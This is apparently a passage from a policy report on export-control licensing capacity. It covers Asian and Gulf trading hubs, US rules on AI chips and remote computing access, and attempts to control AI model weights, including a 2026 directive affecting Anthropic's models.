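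A trading hub with good controls may rank high on the index and still see more diversion than a poor country with little industry and no controls. The index would also be slow to reflect changes like those at BIS, where experienced licensing officers have left, while American laws and commitments are the same as in 2024 and penalties have risen.

### Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

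A case involving two of these countries exposed the weakness of controls outside the regimes. In October 2003, Western governments had the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya's secret nuclear program, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, had made the parts, and associates of the Pakistani nuclear engineer A. Q. Khan had arranged the order through Dubai. Scomi said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia had no general law on strategic exports at the time, so no licensing officer had a reason to look at the drawings of the parts.

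Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in April 2010. The act covers exports, transit, transshipment and brokering, and its control list closely follows the multilateral regimes' lists. The trade ministry coordinates the system, but the act also allowed separate agencies for nuclear energy, communications and pharmaceuticals to issue permits. This puts a specialist in charge of each kind of product, although it makes it harder to get a single answer about a buyer who orders several kinds. Malaysia's 2025 permit rule for AI chips rests on the same act.

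Singapore acted earlier, with a Strategic Goods (Control) Act that has been in force since January 2003 and covers brokering and electronic transfers of technology as well as goods. Singapore's customs officers see the cargo as well as the permits, but they can open only a tiny fraction of the containers. The port handled the equivalent of about 41 million standard containers in 2024, most of them on their way to another country. Officers therefore depend on intelligence, accurate paperwork and tips from other governments, and even an excellent office would miss some violations in that volume of trade.

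The United Arab Emirates adopted a federal law on strategic goods in August 2007. Earlier that year, BIS had proposed a new category for countries with a high risk of diversion, which many saw as a warning to the Emirates. A new law replaced the old one in 2021, and a central federal office now administers the controls. Licensing is difficult there because much of the trade consists of reexports by companies in free zones. A licensing officer has to assess a buyer in a third country and a seller that may have registered only recently, without access to the manufacturer or its engineers.

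The three countries would look similar in a 1540 matrix, with the main boxes filled for each. To tell their offices apart, an analyst would need to know how many officers assess applications, how often they refuse one, how many companies they inspect and how many cases reach a court. Britain publishes some of these figures, and H.R. 8289 would require BIS to report each quarter how many applications it had refused. An AI agreement would have to require all four figures from every member to allow a fair judgment of capacity, because almost every member would pass a checklist of laws.

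### What training has achieved

The United States and the EU have spent many years helping other governments build licensing systems. The US State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security program advises on draft laws, trains licensing and customs officers, and supplies inspection equipment and licensing software. American nuclear laboratories have helped teach customs officers to recognize goods such as maraging steel and pressure gauges. Through the EU's Partner-to-Partner program, officials from European licensing offices, including BAFA, have taught their counterparts abroad.

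The clearest achievement is legislation. Many countries that had no export control law in 2004 now have one, often with a list copied from the EU's, which saves a small office from writing and updating its own technical entries. Malaysia is a plausible success, since it received American help. But it also had other reasons to act, including the embarrassment of the Scomi case, a large export industry and a summit to prepare for, so nobody can say how much the training contributed.

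There is much less evidence about licensing decisions. Organizers can easily count courses and participants, but they tend to describe results in general terms. The European Commission, for example, writes that an October 2024 meeting in Brussels with partner countries, on catch-all controls and company compliance programs, served to strengthen networking, raise awareness and build capacity. A better test would be to give officers the same set of invented applications before a course and a year after it, compare their answers with those of experienced colleagues, and record how many participants still worked in licensing. Governments often move officials every few years, so a country can receive training repeatedly and still have few trained officers.

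Training is therefore more likely to have lasting results when it produces something that does not depend on particular people, such as a law, a checklist or a licensing database. Training cannot give an officer the political support needed to refuse a sale by an influential company. The American experience also suggests that protecting experienced offices is as important as training new ones, because BIS could lose in a year staff it had taken a decade or more to develop.

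| Place | Best available sign of capacity | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 30,500 applications processed in 2025, in 62 days on average | Nearly a fifth of Export Administration's staff have left, and the average omits pending cases |
| Britain | 66 percent of applications on the new system completed within 20 working days in early 2026 | The clock restarts when an exporter amends an application |
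| Germany | General licenses free officers for difficult cases | The ministry described faster processing without giving figures |
| Netherlands | Specialized customs office with an eight-week target | A few chip machine cases demand rare expertise and involve ministers |
| Japan | Approved compliance programs in companies reduce the number of applications | Much depends on exporters checking themselves |
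| Estonia | Several ministries and agencies decide together | The loss of one specialist can leave a gap |
| Malaysia | Law of 2010 covers transit and brokering as well as exports | Several agencies have shared the work of issuing permits |
| Singapore | Customs can compare permits with cargo declarations | Officers can inspect only a tiny share of the containers |
| United Arab Emirates | Central federal office and a law renewed in 2021 | Many reexports pass through companies in free zones |

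## Licensing AI chips and remote use of them

BIS controls AI chips under rules that no multilateral regime agreed on. It issued the first rules on October 7, 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), and has revised them repeatedly since. At first, its officers mainly had to establish how fast a chip was, which they could look up on a data sheet. Since November 2026, they must also find out who will use the chip over the internet from another country.

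Many of the AI chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan go to server factories elsewhere in Asia without entering the United States. American law still covers them under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so a Taiwanese company that sends an Nvidia server from Taipei to Shanghai needs a license from BIS, whatever Taiwan's own law requires. Because of this rule, the United States could control the trade worldwide without first persuading the other 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

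### How the list measures a chip

The American list entry for AI chips is 3A090. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which equals 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula includes the 2 because each of these steps counts as two operations on data sheets. An officer can therefore multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

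Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It performs 16-bit operations half as fast, which gives the same TPP. The data sheet also lists speeds twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but the entry uses the ordinary rate. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368.

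The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the silicon made with an advanced process. It stops a manufacturer from avoiding the control by selling several small, efficient chips instead of one large one. The H100's silicon measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4. The H20's silicon is the same size, but much of its computing capacity is disabled, so its density is about 2.9.

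| TPP | Performance density | Part of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |

The H100 is far above the first limit. The H20 falls 32 points of TPP short of the third row and misses the fourth because its density is below 3.2. It would have been on the list if it had the same speed on 740 square millimeters of silicon or less. The entry also exempts chips below 4,800 TPP that are not designed or marketed for data centers. This excludes most gaming hardware, but it means an officer has to check how a chip is marketed as well as its specifications.

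BIS set these limits in October 2023, when it dropped the data transfer speed test that Nvidia had avoided with the A800. The A800 has a TPP of 4,992, so it needed a license from then on. The limits still apply. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the latest rule, lists no change to them.

### A letter about the H20

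Total processing performance (TPP) does not account for memory. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Training a model depends heavily on computing speed, but running a finished model often depends more on memory speed, so the H20 was good for running models even though it was poor for training them.

In April 2025, BIS informed Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. BIS could instead have lowered the limits on its list or added a memory test, but it can also impose a license requirement on a single exporter this way. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the step as new restrictions on "certain companies' AI chips". A letter is much faster than a new list entry,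 and the exporter cannot design a chip around it before it takes effect. But other governments cannot copy a rule that exists only in a company's correspondence, and the public learned of this one because Nvidia had to warn its investors.

By July the government had changed its mind and promised Nvidia the licenses. In August President Trump confirmed that the company would pay the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. The H20's specifications and the list entry had not changed since March. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and few sales followed.

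### Case-by-case review for China

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into law on January 15, 2026. Licensing officers had previously applied a presumption of denial to such chips. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now review an application case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

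| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Export to China under the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below the list's limits, but covered by the 2025 letter |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

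BIS appears to have set the limits to fit the MI325X, which only just meets both. To qualify, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which excludes new models designed for China.

The exporter must also certify that its sales to China will not delay American customers' orders, and that the total TPP of a product sent to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The exporter must certify that the buyer is not a military end user and will screen anyone who rents the chips from it. The exporter also has to give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

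An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and must do so in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country before they go to China. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced Computing Commodities to China and Macau* (2026), they would presumably incur a 25 percent import tariff that took effect the same day as the rule. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects the money when the chips enter the country.

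Some of these conditions suit a licensing office. A laboratory can measure TPP, and BIS can check shipping totals against company records. But officers who classify pumps and lathes have no particular skill in judging whether an export will delay an American customer's order, which depends on the chip market. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, a small addition to its workload, but each one can involve billions of dollars and months of argument between departments.

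### Approved, not shipped

Export license applications are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power to publish those for Nvidia and AMD chips going to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips and that BIS approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number approved as 879,868.

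EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and names some of the buyers. The figures below include subsidiaries.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | |
| DiDi | | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | | 75,000 |
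| Baidu | 43,000 | |
| BYD | 4,000 | |

These seven account for 572,000 chips, about 65 percent of the total. The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that officials set a ceiling for each buyer and manufacturer, although the published conditions do not include one.

The tables, dated May 11, 2026, mark the transactions for the 879,868 chips "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show that China received them. EconoTimes adds that Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some licenses, and that the records do not show what happened after May. The remaining 2.5 million chips may include some from applications that were pending or that companies had withdrawn, so the figures do not establish a refusal rate of 74 percent.

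The records show which buyers BIS considered acceptable. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters story, all four companies the committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr identifies them as Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, and notes that some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own contracting and does not by itself prohibit exports. But the January rule excludes military end users, so BIS's and the Pentagon's conclusions about the same companies, reached within a few months of each other, are hard to reconcile. The committee also says that Nvidia asked to rely on intermediaries that may be fronts for smugglers. A licensing officer can catch such a request only by knowing the intermediary,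 since the chip and the stated buyer may both look acceptable.

### Computing power for rent

A company in Shanghai can use chips it doesn't own by renting time on servers in Malaysia, sending its data there and receiving the results. For many years BIS did not treat this as an export, because the chip stays where it is and the customer receives neither hardware nor controlled software. Chinese companies could therefore legally rent chips that they could not legally buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces BIS's position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

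The Biden administration tried to deal with this as part of a worldwide system. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 15, 2025, put every country in one of three tiers. According to Miller & Chevalier, the first tier was exempt, the second had a presumption of approval, and the third, which included China, had a presumption of denial. Companies had until May 15 to comply. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, but the text remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

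This left a gap in the controls on shipping chips. Since November 17, 2023, exporters had needed a license to send AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the delivery address was elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into the section that BIS then stopped enforcing, and some exporters wondered whether it still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did. By then a year had passed, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knew how many chips had gone to such companies in that time. The guidance let data centers keep using the chips they already had.

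### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It follows an executive order in using "Super Intelligence" (SI) where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". It makes four main changes.

The most novel change is a license requirement for chips in data centers that supply "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea. The requirement applies to data centers anywhere, including Norway or Japan, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as applying to data centers in embargoed countries.

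"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the 758th chip crosses the limit. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which share work and data over a network as one system. American rules often exempt a foreign product if only a small part of its value is American, but that exemption is not available here.

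The requirement still applies after a chip's first sale. If a data center in Thailand buys 2,000 H200s for local banks and a year later rents 800 of them to a company in Shenzhen, the data center's owner or operator needs a license for the change, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that already had such customers must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews these applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows its users, because BIS says they do not pose the same threat.

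The second change requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the shipments are reported. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports must be monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Johor, Malaysia, without the license a Malaysian competitor would need. BIS also restored earlier license requirements for several other groups of countries.

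The third change affects chip factories. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covers factories that make advanced chips for designers BIS has not approved. Such a factory must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip until certain evidence shows otherwise. Less of this evidence counts if the designer is in a country to which exports need a license. The rule makes it harder for a Chinese designer to order an AI chip from a foreign factory by describing it as a chip that isn't controlled.

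BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without that reach, most of the other provisions would not cover chips made in Taiwan.

These rules can treat the same Chinese company in quite different ways, depending on how it gets its computing power.

| How a company headquartered in China obtains H200 computing power | License | How BIS reviews it |
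|---|---|---|
| Buys chips exported from the United States to China | Required | Case by case, if the exporter meets the January conditions |
| Buys chips for its own data center in Malaysia | Required | Presumption of denial |
| Rents 758 chips or more in Malaysia | Required | Case by case |
| Rents fewer | Not required by the remote-access rule | None |
| Rents any number for a commercial recommender system | Not required by the remote-access rule | None |

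The first two rows are hard to justify on security grounds. American officials can probably inspect a data center in Malaysia more easily than one in China, where the commerce ministry arranges their visits, yet the Malaysian purchase is the one BIS expects to refuse. The amounts are also inconsistent, since a single approval for 75,000 H200s in China covers 99 times the computing power at which a rental abroad needs a license. The January rule came from a presidential decision to sell chips and the November rule from worries about evasion, and nobody seems to have reconciled them.

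### What an officer now has to find out

An officer who knows that a shipment contains H200s can classify it in minutes. The remote-access rule requires answers that no data sheet contains.

For example, an operator in Johor with 2,000 H200s might rent 500 to a game company in Shenzhen and 300 to a startup in Singapore. The Shenzhen rental comes to 7.9 million TPP and needs no license under this part of the rule. But if the game company owns the startup through a holding company in the Cayman Islands, the combined total is 12.7 million TPP and the operator needs a license. The officer has to trace the ownership of a customer's customer, often in countries that do not publish company owners.

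Under the definition of linked data centers, an officer has to decide when two data centers work as a unified whole, which is an engineering question because almost all data centers exchange some data. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together and whether to separate Chinese customers' computing from other customers'. Some operators will presumably rearrange their networks to stay below the limit, much as Nvidia redesigned its chips.

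The exemption for recommender systems depends on what the software does. The same H200s can rank videos and later train a language model, and the operator may not be able to tell which they are doing. As with other catch-all controls, the requirement also depends on "knowledge". An exporter needs a license if, at the time of the sale, it knows or deliberately avoids finding out that the data center will serve such customers above the limit. The officer may have to judge what the exporter should have suspected about a tenant that had not yet signed a lease.

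TPP also measures computing speed, not how long a customer uses the chips. Under the remote-access provision, a company that rents 1,000 H200s for a week needs a license, but one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though it gets 36 times as much computing.

The applicants will also be unfamiliar to BIS, since a data center operator abroad may have bought its servers from a local dealer and never dealt with the agency. The operator has 90 days to "obtain" a license, so applying within that time is not enough. At BIS's recent pace, an operator that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline.

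Operators also have reason to worry about remote access they provided before the rule. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about whether that access was legal "significant but contestable". Many companies had relied on the 2009 opinion. If BIS now treats some of those arrangements as violations, officers will have to consider an applicant's past conduct under an interpretation the applicant could not have known at the time.

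### Who wrote it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

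There are sensible reasons for this arrangement. The Treasury runs American financial sanctions and has long experience of tracing owners, which is much of what the new rule requires. The National Security Council can settle disputes between departments that would otherwise delay a rule for months. But BIS employs the people who know how exporters read a definition and what can be learned from an application form. Agencies rarely point out in public that others wrote their rules, and the wording reads more like a disclaimer than a compliment. BIS also issued the rule without first asking for comments, as the law allows. Operators and chip companies are already bound by it and have until January 19, 2027, to point out problems. The intrusion software episode showed that such comments can reveal serious ones.

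### What other governments require

An older entry on the Wassenaar control list unintentionally covers some AI hardware. It applies to computers above 70 weighted teraflops and counts only 64-bit operations, which scientists use for simulations. A server with eight H100s reaches roughly 8 × 34 × 0.9 = 245 weighted teraflops, so it should be controlled in any country that copies the Wassenaar list. Eight H20s reach only about 7, because Nvidia cut that chip's 64-bit speed to about one trillion operations per second. AI needs much shorter numbers, so manufacturers can reduce 64-bit speed without making a chip much worse for AI, and the entry may not cover newer chips.

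Governments that want to control AI chips as such have had to write their own rules.

| Government | Rule on AI chips |
|---|---|
| European Union | Own entry for advanced computing circuits, 3A501, in force since November 20, 2026 |
| Britain | Own control on chips suited to training AI, with an update due on December 1, 2026 |
| Japan | Trade ministry announced controls on advanced semiconductors in January 2025 |
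| South Korea | Relies mainly on the regimes' lists |
| Taiwan | List based on the EU's, and approval needed since June 2025 for exports to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC |
| Malaysia | Permit needed since July 2025 to export, transship or transit American AI chips |
| Singapore | List based on those of the regimes and the EU, with no separate permit rule for AI chips |

The EU and British entries are the closest to the American one, since they describe chips by technical characteristics and apply to all exporters. They matter less than the American one because neither Europe nor Britain makes many of these chips, although both have data center operators that could resell used ones. A company in Frankfurt that sells its old H100s to a dealer in Dubai may now need one license from Germany's BAFA and another from the American BIS, and the two agencies could disagree.

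South Korea's position is unusual because its companies make much of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. BIS controls that memory separately, under 3A090.c, and applies the control to Korean factories through the foreign direct product rule. The Korean government therefore has less need to add the memory to its own control list, but it also has little say in which customers its largest exporters may supply.

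Malaysia's rule relies on the catch-all provision of its 2010 act. An exporter that knows or suspects that someone will misuse an unlisted item must notify the authorities at least 30 days before the item leaves the country. The government introduced the rule as a stopgap while it considered adding the chips to its control list. The rule covers AI chips of American origin, so it helps enforce US policy and would not apply to an equally fast Chinese chip.

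Singapore's ministers have said that they expect companies to respect foreign export controls, but that Singapore has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral rules. In February 2025, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about the final user of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The fraud charge does not depend on whether the chips were subject to export controls.

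None of these seven governments appears to license the rental of computing power, so BIS has to rely on their cooperation to enforce its remote-access rule in their territory. Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the American system. These threats may produce quicker results than years of negotiation in Vienna, especially in Malaysia and Singapore, whose data center industries depend on Nvidia. But these governments have no vote on the limits, and they may be reluctant to enforce a rule that favors American cloud companies over their own.

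### Whether the controls work

Demand is the first evidence that the controls have an effect. Companies asked BIS for permission to sell 3.4 million chips to China in what appears to have been about half a year, which they probably wouldn't have done if Chinese buyers could get enough good chips elsewhere. Smugglers have allegedly built replicas of servers, and Chinese companies rent computers thousands of kilometers away. People don't usually go to such trouble to get around a control that has no effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

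Supporters can add that a chip control can work even if some chips get through. Chinese companies left with fewer and slower chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, even if they still train some excellent models. The supply chain also favors the United States, because few companies can make the chips or the machines used to produce them.

DeepSeek is also the opponents' best example. The performance of its V3 model surprised many American researchers in December 2024. DeepSeek reported training the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. The H800 computes as fast as the H100 but, like the A800, has slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek's engineers successfully worked around the slower connections that the control had forced on them.

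The 2,048 chips had a combined TPP of 32 million, 2.7 times the new limit on renting, so renting them abroad would now require a license. Training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A company that rented 757 H200s, one fewer than the number that needs a license, could do the same amount of computing in about five months instead of two. It could go faster by renting from two operators whose data centers are not linked. The limit would obstruct the much larger training runs that leading companies now do, but a patient customer could still train a model like V3 without applying for a license.

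Opponents also argue that the controls have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. China's government discouraged purchases of the H20, which suggests it values independence from Nvidia more than the extra computing power, at least for chips of that quality. If so, the sales Nvidia loses fund Huawei's research. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because China was already subsidizing its chip industry before 2022 and would surely have continued.

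There is fairly strong evidence that the controls have made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China, but only weak evidence that they have kept Chinese companies from building capable models. The effect of a steady policy is also hard to judge, because there has not been one. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the United States restricted the H20, allowed it again, opened case-by-case review for a chip with almost seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP), approved 879,868 chips for China, and then restricted the renting of chips outside China. Licensing officers carried out these decisions, and better officers would not have made them more consistent.

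## Licensing AI models and technical data

Customs officers can inspect shipments for smuggled chips, but a trained AI model is a set of numbers, called model weights, that anyone with the file can copy. A customer abroad can also use the model without receiving the file. Export law has covered information as well as goods for decades, so licensing offices have rules that might apply both to sending weights abroad and to letting foreign customers use a model remotely. The United States has tried twice to apply such rules to AI models. The first attempt was an entry on its control list, which it never enforced. The second, a letter to a single company, took two models off the market for almost three weeks.

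### Exports without a shipment

Under American, British and EU law, sending controlled software or technology abroad electronically is an export. The EU's dual-use regulation also covers making a file available to people outside the Union. A company in Munich may therefore need a license before it gives a partner in Brazil the password to a folder of controlled drawings.

Customs officers cannot check exports sent electronically. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send in about 13 minutes. The licensing office depends on the company to apply, and on the company's records to find out later whether it should have. Under American regulations, sending or storing unclassified software or technology with end-to-end encryption has not counted as an export since 2016 if the company meets certain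 conditions, so it can keep an encrypted backup on a foreign server.

The American rule on releasing technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, which worried security researchers in 2015, also applies to AI companies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule treats such a release as a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An AI company in San Francisco that gives controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a work visa has therefore exported it to India. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. The EU has no equivalent rule. Japan's depends mainly on where a person lives, though in 2022 Japan extended it to some residents under strong foreign influence.

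Lawfare warns that even an informal discussion with a foreign national about how a model could help weaponize anthrax might count as an export under the separate American rules for defense-related technical data. Safety teams at AI companies need to have such discussions, and many of these teams include foreign nationals.

American export regulations exempt most information that its owner has made available to the public without restricting further distribution. Wassenaar's lists contain a similar exemption for software and technology "in the public domain", so a country that copies the lists copies the exemption too. A company's confidential test results generally do not qualify. BIS can narrow the American exemption. Since 2020 it has required a license to post online certain files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm.

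| Rule | Unpublished weights | Open weights | Access through a website or programming interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer | Sending the file abroad is an export | Exempt | Traditionally no export, because the customer receives no copy |
| Release to a foreign national in the United States | A deemed export if the weights are controlled | Exempt | Disputed since June 2026 |
| Publication exemption | Does not apply | Applies to the weights and later copies | Does not apply to the weights, uncertain for the model's answers |

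The exemption has its largest effect on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, though export controls can still work at other points. Ending the exemption for weights would also raise a constitutional question in the United States. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate these models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build free speech protections into any licensing system.

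### Entry 4E091

BIS first put model weights on its control list on January 15, 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Entry 4E091 covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong, puts this threshold at roughly twice the computing used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the entry was mainly aimed at future models.

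The entry excluded published weights, so a company with a model above the threshold would have needed a license to send the weights to a laboratory in Brazil but not to publish them worldwide. The exclusion made more sense in early 2025 than this example suggests, because the best open models were then less capable than the best closed ones.

The government abandoned the Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and confirmed that it had never been enforced. Licensing officers therefore gained no experience deciding applications under the entry. Unpublished weights are now unlisted technology, which generally needs a license only for embargoed destinations or under a catch-all control.

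### Ten to the twenty-sixth

The threshold for maraging steel works because a centrifuge rotor needs strong steel and a laboratory can measure the steel's strength. Training computation measures an input to an AI model, and it is only loosely related to what the model can do.

A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply a model's parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. By this estimate, a model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just pass 10^26 operations. A licensing officer with a copy of the weights could count the parameters, but would have to get the number of tokens from the developer's records.

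Training compute has advantages as a measure because developers know it before training starts and it depends on expensive hardware, as Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes. But the article calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk". Developers can arrange their training to stay under a threshold, and better algorithms produce equally capable models with less compute. Inexpensive further training after the main run can also change what a model does.

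DeepSeek's V3 model illustrates the problem. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

Safeguards are another difficulty, because they can turn the same weights into two quite different products. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners who defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. A threshold based on training computation would not distinguish between them. Officials could use it to choose which models to test, but they would still need the tests to decide which ones to restrict.

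### The letter of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released the two models on June 9. On June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could access either model. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

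Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter to a single company, like the one BIS had sent Nvidia about the H20 chip in 2025, and it covered every foreign national in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly, but about chip exports to particular buyers in China, often before publishing a general rule.

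Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for requiring a license. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, a catch-all control for items at risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

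According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter said a license would be needed to send a model out of the United States, move it between foreign countries, transfer it within a foreign country, or release it to a foreign person in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. In theory it could have applied for licenses through BIS's ordinary online system. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign users and one in a thousand of those had needed a separate license, BIS would have received 100,000 applications, which would take more than three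 years to process at its 2025 pace.

### Whether using a model is an export

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would have affected the company's foreign staff but not its customers.

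Export controls could plausibly apply to a model's individual answers. The export regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. An answer that explained how to build a controlled cyberattack tool might meet that definition, and the user would have received it. However, Just Security has argued that officials designed these rules for fixed information passing between known parties, whereas a model can produce unlimited new text for anonymous users. Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not specify any kind of answer.

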